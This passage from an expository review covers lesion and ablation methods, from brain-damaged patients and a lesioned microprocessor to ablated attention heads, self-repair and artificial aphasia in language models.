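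The multivariate methods did better throughout, but they were not always reliable. When the score was the average of two areas, Shapley analysis marked about 15 wrong areas and pattern prediction about 20. Most of these false contributions were small. They made up 19 per cent of the total for Shapley analysis and 9 per cent for pattern prediction, compared with 87 per cent or more for the other two methods. The result for two redundant areas with 10 per cent noise is hard to interpret, because pattern prediction had a reported accuracy of 100 per cent but an error of 95 per cent as measured by false contributions.

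The comparison may be biased towards the multivariate methods, because Zavaglia and colleagues trained them in two or three ways and kept the more accurate results. If they judged accuracy by the known answer, a researcher with real patients couldn't do the same. They also cite a study by Ivanova and colleagues that found no clear winner between five methods of the simpler kind and eight multivariate ones. The safest conclusion is that a significant area may well have nothing to do with the function, and that the better method depends on how the responsible areas interact.

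### A double dissociation without separate modules

Even with perfect maps of the damage and a genuine double dissociation, researchers might be wrong to infer two modules, one for each task. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, argued this using a neural network that reads words by way of their meanings.

Two real patients had shown the pattern he wanted to explain. CAV read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete ones, while PW read 13 per cent and 67 per cent. Each patient was better than the other at one kind of word, so this was not a resource artefact of the kind Bullinaria describes. The obvious explanation was that the brain has separate systems for abstract and concrete words.

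Plaut's network had no such systems. It learned 40 words, passing each from letter units through ten hidden units to 98 units for features of meaning. Ten "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and corrected incomplete patterns. The concrete words had more features than the abstract ones, so they benefited more from this correction. Both kinds of word used all of these connections, but removing those between the letter and hidden units mainly impaired abstract words, while removing those to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words.

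Bullinaria replies that this is mostly a dispute about the word "module". The two sets of connections do different jobs, and the double dissociation correctly shows this. The mistake would be to label the two sets "abstract words" and "concrete words".

That reply doesn't cover another of Plaut's results. According to Malharin and colleagues, random damage to either set of connections sometimes produced the opposite of the usual deficit. Two patients with the same amount of damage in the same place could therefore form a double dissociation by chance. Bullinaria's objection to such results is that a single unit in a small network can matter so much that it acts as a module. In Bullinaria's larger networks, these double dissociations disappeared and only single dissociations remained. The objection is reasonable here because Plaut used layers of ten units.

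Malharin and colleagues looked for the effect in a simpler network without hidden units. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed 10 to 80 per cent of the connections at random. Damage between spelling and meaning usually impaired abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 simulated patients had the opposite pattern. Damage among the meaning units almost always impaired concrete words more. This repeats half of Plaut's result, but by a lenient standard that counted any difference between the two kinds of word, however small.

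The finding is still a warning about published case studies, which tend to describe unusual patients. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that apparent double dissociations can be the two ends of a bell curve. If 100 patients each do two tasks, and the differences between their two scores are normally distributed around zero, the most extreme patient in each direction will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations from the average. A researcher who reported only those two patients would have an impressive double dissociation. Testing a group of patients with similar damage would show whether those two were exceptions.

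### Transistors for Donkey Kong

Plaut's network produced a dissociation without the expected modules. Lesions can also fail to reveal modules that do exist. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* with a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check their conclusions.

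Jonas and Kording disabled each of the 3,510 transistors in a simulated MOS 6502 microprocessor in turn and tested whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. A game counted as working if its first picture appeared. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were each necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. By the usual logic of lesion studies, some of those 186 would be "Donkey Kong transistors" and others "Space Invaders transistors".

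Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading. The transistors form parts such as adders, which add binary numbers, and a game fails if it happens to need an operation that the damaged part can no longer perform. The lesions correctly showed what each game needed to start, but the games were poor tasks for finding out what the parts do. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would reveal more if the experimenter could make the processor repeat a single operation, such as addition. Neuroscientists can rarely isolate one operation of the brain this way.

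Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude instead that researchers should damage parts in combination, as they did with a small network that plays Space Invaders. This could reveal backups among the roughly 1,565 transistors whose loss had no effect on any game. But it would not solve the main problem, because even a complete list of the combinations that stop Donkey Kong would describe the parts in terms of that game rather than operations such as addition.

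The type of lesion also matters. Jonas and Kording left each disabled transistor permanently switched on, so it could keep sending a false signal to the rest of the circuit. This is more like a constantly active brain region than one destroyed by a stroke. Switching the transistors off might have given a different list.

### The patient who did not look at the eyes

The case of a patient known as SM shows how mapping the visual information a person uses can correct such a misleading label. SM has rare damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain, and she had great difficulty recognising fear in faces but not most other emotions. The simplest interpretation of this single dissociation was that the amygdala is responsible for recognising fear. But SM might also have struggled with fear because it is one of the harder expressions to recognise.

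In 2005 Adolphs and colleagues, including Gosselin, used Bubbles to compare which parts of a face SM and ten people without brain damage relied on. SM used the eyes much less. Recordings of her eye movements showed that she seldom looked at the eyes spontaneously, whatever the expression. When the researchers told her to look at them, she recognised fear as well as anyone else.

She ignored the eyes in every expression, but this mattered most for fear. *The perceptual saliency of fearful eyes and smiles* describes earlier Bubbles experiments, which had found that people recognise fear mainly from the eyes. In *The eyes are not the window to basic emotions*, Blais, Roy and colleagues (2012) later found that the mouth was the most useful feature across eight expressions taken together. Someone who ignores the eyes can therefore still recognise many emotions.

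Bubbles traced SM's difficulty recognising fear to her not using the eyes, but did not show why she didn't use them. The map would look the same whether she failed to look at the eyes or saw them but could not interpret them. Instructing her to look at the eyes separated these explanations, because it would not have helped if the amygdala were necessary for interpreting fearful eyes. Her success shows that the rest of her brain could recognise fear once it had the right information, and that she lacked the tendency to seek it out.

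Most case studies of this kind measured only how well patients performed, so they could not have found this. *The independence of expression and identity in face-processing*, a review of such studies, names the study of SM as an exception.

The evidence about what the amygdala normally does is weaker. *Amygdala lesions in rhesus macaques decrease attention to threat* also found that monkeys with amygdala damage looked at the eyes less than other monkeys, but suggests that the main deficit, in both the monkeys and SM, is insensitivity to threatening expressions. This insensitivity could explain why SM did not seek out the eyes, but not why an instruction restored her performance. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* reports that about half the known patients with amygdala damage recognise fear normally. If the explanation of SM's deficit applies to them too, a Bubbles experiment should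 show that they still use the eyes.

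## Lesioning a network

Someone studying a network can remove any part, see what fails, put the part back and remove another, whereas a neuropsychologist has to work with whatever damage a stroke or disease has caused. The weights stay fixed, so the network doesn't relearn anything between lesions. The experimenter also chooses which parts to remove together, while in a stroke this depends on the arteries affected. Remote effects and interactions between parts still complicate the results, and the experimenter has the new problem of choosing what the rest of the network receives in place of the missing part.

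### The procedure

The experimenter measures how well the intact network does a task, disables a part, runs the same inputs again and compares the scores. The part can be as small as one connection or one neuron. In a convolutional network it is often a channel, which is the output of one filter over the whole image. Most language models are transformers, where it is usually an attention head, which brings in information from earlier words. Each layer has several heads side by side and a feed-forward network, which processes each word separately. The heads and the feed-forward network add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

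As with patients, the experimenter also needs a control task, preferably one that is equally hard. Random lesions of the same size are another control. If removing 20 chosen heads lowers accuracy from 90 to 70 per cent, but removing 20 random heads usually does the same, the chosen heads are not special. If the chosen set were no different from a random one, it would lower accuracy more than all of 99 random sets only 1 time in 100.

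*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports a case where comparison with random lesions changed the conclusion. The researchers ranked the 324 attention heads of a model of gene activity by how well each one reflected known regulatory links between genes. Removing 20 random heads lowered the model's score more than removing the highest-ranked heads did, but only from about 0.704 to 0.697.

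### When zero is not neutral

The simplest lesion sets a part's output to zero. That is neutral only if later layers treat zero as an absence of information. Suppose a neuron's output is 6 for a true statement and 4 for a false one, and later layers treat 5 as neutral. For a true statement, the possible replacements have these effects:

| Replacement | Value | Signal that later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
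| Zero | 0 | "false", at five times the normal strength |
| Average over equal numbers of true and false statements | 5 | neutral |
| Value from a matching false statement | 4 | "false" |
| Value from a random statement | 4 or 6 | "false" half the time, otherwise no change |
| Output of fresh random weights | unpredictable | arbitrary |

If this neuron is set to zero, the network may reject every true statement and reject false ones more confidently than usual. An experimenter who tested only true statements would overestimate how much the network depends on the neuron.

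Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. If *a* is the neuron's normal value, *a*′ its value for a matching input of the opposite class, *m* the midpoint between them and *v* the replacement, the dose is

*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*) ÷ (*a*′ − *a*).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 is neutral, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite class. In the example, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of 2 × 5 ÷ (4 − 6), or −5. Setting it to the average is safer, but isn't neutral for every input. When a neuron's values for the two classes are close together, a small distance from their midpoint is a large dose. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 with average values.

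Setting a component's output to zero can also disturb parts of the network unrelated to the lesion. In a transformer, later layers are trained on a residual stream that contains each component's usual output. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing even an irrelevant component can therefore give later components inputs outside their usual distribution, and that replacing its output with its average is much less likely to do so.

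Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of the part's information, from spoofing, the harm caused by false information in the replacement. To minimize spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage on the task. A constant carries no information about the input, so the deletion is complete. A random replacement unrelated to the input can't do better, because its average damage is an average over constants and so can't be lower than the damage from the best constant.

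They tried this on GPT-2 small, an early language model. Each prompt mentions two people, such as Mary and John, and stops just before naming the person John gives something to, so the next word should be "Mary". For the median component, replacing its output with zero did nine times as much damage as using the best constant. A value from a random other prompt did almost six times as much, and the average did three times as much. Most of the apparent importance of these components therefore came from the replacement value. But fitting the best constant is a small piece of retraining, and it may find a value that helps the network compensate for the missing component. The damage measured this way is best treated as the least that losing the component could cause.

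Swapping in a value from a chosen input is a narrower test of whether a part carries the information that distinguishes the two inputs. The result can differ a lot from the result of zeroing the same part. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports a substantial gap between the two methods in all five cases it covers, and treats them as different operations rather than two estimates of one quantity.

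### The Space Invaders network

Fakhar and Hilgetag's network for playing Space Invaders has only 19 neurons and 51 connections, so they could lesion every one of them. It receives 12 numbers that summarise two frames of the game, and its six output neurons compete to determine the next action. An evolutionary algorithm produced the wiring and the weights. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. It scored 175 when it received noise instead of the game input and 129 when its weights were shuffled, so it had learned a little about the game.

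Three of their results seem to contradict one another. Removing neuron 0, with all 11 of its connections, made almost no difference, but cutting only its connection to itself did more harm than cutting any other connection. A Shapley analysis, which averages over lesions of many parts at once, ranked neuron 0 as the most important neuron.

The output of neuron 0 stands for doing nothing. An input called −4 excites the neuron, and its connection to itself, the loop, inhibits it. Suppose the input alone would raise neuron 0 to 3, the loop lowers it to 1, and the strongest other action is at 2.

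| Connections left | Activity of neuron 0 | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| Input and loop | 1 | plays |
| Loop only | 0 | plays |
| Input only | 3 | stands still and gets shot |
| Neither | 0 | plays |

Cutting only the loop severely impairs performance because nothing restrains the input any longer, but removing the whole neuron is harmless because the input disappears as well. If the loop is already missing, cutting the input restores performance, as in the Sprague effect.

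The same table gives the Shapley values of the two connections if playing counts as 1 and standing still as 0. Adding the loop first changes nothing, and adding it after the input raises the score from 0 to 1, so its average contribution is ½. Adding the input first lowers the score from 1 to 0, and adding it after the loop changes nothing, so its average is −½. Fakhar and Hilgetag found this pattern in the real network, where the loop had a high positive value and the input a large negative one. Cutting the input alone had shown no particular effect.

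They attribute the high rank of neuron 0 to its loop, but that can't be the whole explanation, because removing the neuron also removes the loop. Its value must come from combinations in which other neurons are missing too. In a random ordering of the 19 neurons, neuron 0 comes last, with all the others in place, only one time in 19. Perhaps damage elsewhere weakens the other actions. A disconnected neuron 0, resting at a fixed level, might then win the competition, while an intact one would stay suppressed.

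Neuron 0 is thus dispensable in the intact network, but it matters on average across damaged versions, and its loop is necessary as long as the input is there. An engineer who wants to know what happens if only neuron 0 fails should rely on the single lesion, although Fakhar and Hilgetag call the single lesions biased. The Shapley value is better for finding parts whose role depends on other parts. It doesn't show what that role is, so the researchers had to watch the neurons' activity during games to work out what the loop did.

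They also found that the single lesions that did the most harm caused the largest changes in the correlations between neurons' activity, which seemed to support the single-lesion ranking. The Shapley values showed no such relation. Both measures in the first comparison came from the same lesions and shared their limitations, so their agreement did not independently confirm the ranking.

### Multiple lesions in larger networks

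*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to much larger networks by sampling combinations of lesions. One was Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts language model with 56 billion parameters. Each of its 32 layers contains eight small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each word to a few of them. Mixtral has 256 experts in all.

One expert in an early layer was important for arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. Removing the other seven in that layer made little difference. The researchers then ranked all the experts by their value for simple arithmetic and tested the ranking on school mathematics problems, of which the intact model solved about 65 per cent. Removing the 70 least valuable experts lowered accuracy by 14 per cent, about as much as removing a single highly valuable one. With the top 40 removed, the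 model solved none of the problems. The ranking was produced without using these problems, so the results are good evidence for it.

Training also affects how widely computation is distributed across a network's neurons. Dixit and colleagues trained digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons. Removing the 40 most valuable neurons reduced accuracy to chance in a network trained with a penalty on large weights, but to about 50 per cent in one trained without it. The same lesion can therefore have very different effects on two networks that do the task equally well.

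### Does selectivity predict importance?

Lesions of many parts take a lot of computing, so it would be convenient to recognise an important unit by what it responds to. A common index of selectivity is

(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) ÷ (*μ*₁ + *μ*₂),

where *μ*₁ is the unit's average response to its preferred class and *μ*₂ its average response to all the others. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has an index of 0.8, and it is tempting to call it a cat detector.

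In 2018 Morcos and colleagues removed units from image classifiers and found that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much overall accuracy fell. Later that year Bolei Zhou and colleagues confirmed this and also measured accuracy on each class separately. They found that removing one unit could greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes, and that the unit's selectivity helped predict this loss.

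The two results are compatible because accuracy averaged over many classes hides a deficit specific to a few. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one of 1,000 equally common classes from 80 to 30 per cent, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. Someone looking for specialised units therefore has to measure accuracy on each class separately.

In 2022 Dobs and colleagues looked for specialisation on a larger scale. They trained one network to recognise both faces and objects, and ranked its units by how much performance on each task dropped without them. Removing the units that mattered most for faces impaired face recognition much more than object recognition, and removing those that mattered most for objects did the reverse. The researchers hadn't built separate face and object systems into the network, so the separation must have developed during training. They also found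 separation, to varying degrees, for other categories.

This is a double dissociation with known lesions, and it involves large groups of units instead of the few that mattered in Plaut's small network. It shows that the two groups contribute differently to the two tasks, but not that either group has a function as simple as recognising faces. Ranking units by how much their removal harms performance makes some dissociation likely on the images used for the ranking, so a convincing test needs new images.

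Selectivity has not proved a reliable guide to importance in later work on transformers either. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes a translation model in which only 17 of 48 heads caused a substantial drop in performance when removed. Some heads with readable attention patterns were dispensable, while some with obscure patterns were critical. Weight size can also mislead. In Dixit and colleagues' digit classifiers with about 50 hidden neurons and no penalty on large weights, it had almost no correlation with a neuron's Shapley value.

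### Self-repair

Removing an important part of a network can do little harm, because other parts compensate for its absence. Researchers call this self-repair, although it happens within a single run of the network and the weights don't change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer of a language model was removed, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might encourage backups.

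Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give an example from the task with Mary and John. In GPT-2 small, three heads are mainly responsible for writing the correct name. The intact model's raw score for that name is 2.57 higher than for the other name. Removing the three heads reduces this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate for the loss. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

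A backup that is completely inactive in the intact model looks exactly like an irrelevant head, so no single lesion can identify it. Gong and colleagues therefore measured the effect of removing each candidate with the three main heads present and again without them, and ranked the candidates by how much larger the effect was without them. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model.

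Their control was stricter than random lesions of equal size. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to task performance and overall change in the output. When they removed these sets instead, the figure fell to 40 per cent, slightly below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The backups therefore depend on which heads are removed, not just on how badly the model is disturbed.

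Self-repair is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it in Pythia-1B across a million words and word fragments, and found that removing a head still left a small but noticeable change in the output. Self-repair occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no later layers to compensate for them. Part of the reason is normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If two components contribute 3 and 4 at right angles, their total has a length of 5, and dividing by it gives 0.6 and 0.8. Without the first component, the second is divided by 4 instead and becomes 1, so its contribution grows even though its own output hasn't changed.

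Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair was already happening before the lesion. Suppose a main part adds 3 to the score for the right answer and a later part subtracts a third of that amount. The score is 2, and removing the main part lowers it to 0. The loss is 2 instead of 3 because the later part no longer subtracts 1, but an experimenter might conclude that another part had replaced a third of the lost signal.

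They tested this by weakening the signal in steps instead of deleting it. The steps matter because full deletion can't distinguish between the last two rows of this table, which shows what a second part might contribute to the right answer:

| Second part | Full signal from main part | Half signal | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brake | −1 | −½ | 0 |
| Support and opposition that cancel out | 0 | ½ | 1 |
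| A backup that switches on after total loss | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In four language models judging whether statements were true, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later components. The contributions of 68 components changed reliably with the signal, 52 of them in the opposite direction to it. Straight lines fitted to the contributions at three signal strengths predicted those at intermediate strengths well, with *R*² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. These results fit the first two rows better than the third.

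This account doesn't have to conflict with Gong and colleagues' backups. A pure brake would matter less once the main heads were removed, so their method would not select it. But a head whose support and opposition cancel out would look inactive before the removal and important after it, and their method would correctly identify it as a backup. Weakening the main heads gradually would show whether the eight backups respond in proportion or switch on. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small responded in proportion, all of them against the main signal. Their evidence from larger models comes from a single task with one-word answers, and they don't rule out true switches elsewhere.

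### Artificial aphasia

Four studies from 2026 compare damaged language models with people who have aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. In Broca's aphasia, speech is slow, short and ungrammatical, while comprehension is relatively good. In Wernicke's aphasia, speech is fluent but makes little sense. All four use data from patients, and they disagree about how similar the damaged models are to the patients.

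In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained copies of two models on transcripts of patients' speech and identified the components this training relied on most. They then damaged up to 2 per cent of those components in the original models by silencing them or randomizing their weights. These lesions lowered scores on a text version of a clinical test more than random lesions of the same size did, and one damaged model answered "Yes" when asked how it was.

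The comparison with random lesions shows that the chosen components matter for language. It is weaker evidence that they are related to aphasia, because training on any transcripts might rely on the same components. Lesioning components chosen with transcripts of healthy speakers would be a better control. The test also gave only a total score, which measures the severity of aphasia but not its type. The Broca and Wernicke lesions led to similar scores in OLMo, an ordinary transformer, and to scores that differed more in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts version. A score in the clinical range also means little, because the intact models scored only 94.0 to 94.8, just above the aphasia threshold of 93.8.

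*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct search. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish healthy speech, several types of aphasia and the garbled text of broken models, and chose one of these categories as a target. They asked a model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich, and removed each attention head in turn to see which removals made the answer look most like the target. They then removed heads together, starting with those that had the strongest effect, until the classifier gave the target a probability above one half. Finally, they restored every head whose removal was unnecessary.

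This worked in 38 of 42 settings, which covered seven models, two prompts and three targets: Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and aphasia of any type. Experts agreed with the classifier on 90 per cent of the damaged models' answers. In one model, the search removed 101 heads, after which its version of the Cinderella story was a few broken phrases, although its output still included a claim to know the story.

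The lesions for different types shared many heads. In the median case, 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the other one, and across 13 pairs of lesions the overlap was three times that expected by chance. If removing a head made an answer more like Broca's aphasia, it usually made it more like Wernicke's too. The researchers interpret this as entanglement between the two types. It could also mean that both searches began with heads whose loss damages language in general.

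Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, didn't search for a symptom. They zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one component at a time, in five models with about a billion parameters each, and scored 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia. They scored 6,000 responses from people in the same way, a sixth of them healthy. The results were very different:

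| Symptom | People's responses | Models' responses |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Going off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently in the human and model texts. In a smaller set scored by speech-language experts, 50 of 306 human texts met the definition of a classical syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did. The definition is strict, since most human texts didn't meet it either, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

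The excess of loops may simply come from how Roll and colleagues generated text. They had the models always choose the most likely next word, with no penalty for repetition, which encourages loops. The study with the classifier applied such a penalty because some of its intact models looped without one. This difference can explain part of the disagreement, but not why damaged models so rarely have difficulty finding words. Setting the weights to zero doesn't seem to be responsible, because replacing them with their averages gave similar results.

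In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added noise to the weights of LLaVA, a vision-language model, and had it name 175 pictures repeatedly. They compared its errors with those of 88 stroke patients and found a partial resemblance. For six of eight kinds of response, the model and the patients tended to give that response to the same pictures, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. The correlations were not significant for the other two kinds, which were wrong words that sound like the right one, such as "mat" for "cat", and invented words unrelated to the right one.

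The researchers had predicted both exceptions because the model assembles fragments of text and never plans sounds. Their explanation is plausible, but invented words that resemble the right one also involve sounds, and those errors did correlate between the patients and the model. The correlations need not come from a shared mechanism, since a stethoscope may be hard for both the patients and the model to name because the word is rare. Leaving aside failures to respond, the patients' most common error on a picture was never also the model's most common.

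### Lesions chosen for their symptom

The classifier-guided search shows that lesions with aphasia-like effects exist, while Roll and colleagues' survey shows that they are not typical. Both can be true of the same model. If one lesion in 1,000 happened to make a model's answer look like Broca's aphasia, someone who tried 5,000 lesions at random would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one, and a guided search would need fewer attempts.

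A lesion chosen this way proves that the damage can cause the symptom on the prompt used in the search, but it doesn't show that the removed heads normally do the job that fails in Broca's aphasia. Carter and colleagues' search for small sets of pixels had the same weakness, because it selected any pixels that were enough for one network to classify the image.

The search study also tested the lesions on new prompts. The Broca and Wernicke lesions produced their target type in only 1 of 184 answers to these prompts, but they did cause general damage, and the median score on 15 short questions fell from 8.5 to 4. The heads are therefore necessary for good language, but the particular syndrome depended mostly on the match between lesion and prompt.

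Restoring just one head while the model read the prompt undid the lesion for a median of 83 per cent of the lesioned heads. The researchers took this as a sign that the heads act together as a circuit. But the search had already restored every head it could without losing the symptom, so each remaining head was necessary by design, and any set left by such pruning would look tightly connected. Most answers after restoring a head were garbled rather than normal, which also suggests that the lesion lay in a narrow range between two kinds of failure.

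A useful control would be to repeat the whole search for a target with no clinical meaning, such as the style of an arbitrary group of healthy speakers. If the search succeeded as often, the 38 successes out of 42 would reflect its ability to match targets more than anything specific to aphasia. Random lesions of equal size can't replace this control, because they aren't selected from thousands of candidates as the search's lesions are.

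The same study shows that the models could give the intended type of answer to the new prompts. The researchers also left models intact and added a fixed pattern to their activity, calculated as the average difference in activity between reading patients' transcripts and reading healthy speakers'. On new prompts, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 when the same models were lesioned. The researchers had used the classifier to choose where and how strongly to add the pattern, but from only 64 options. The pattern came from many patients, while the lesions only had to work on one answer.
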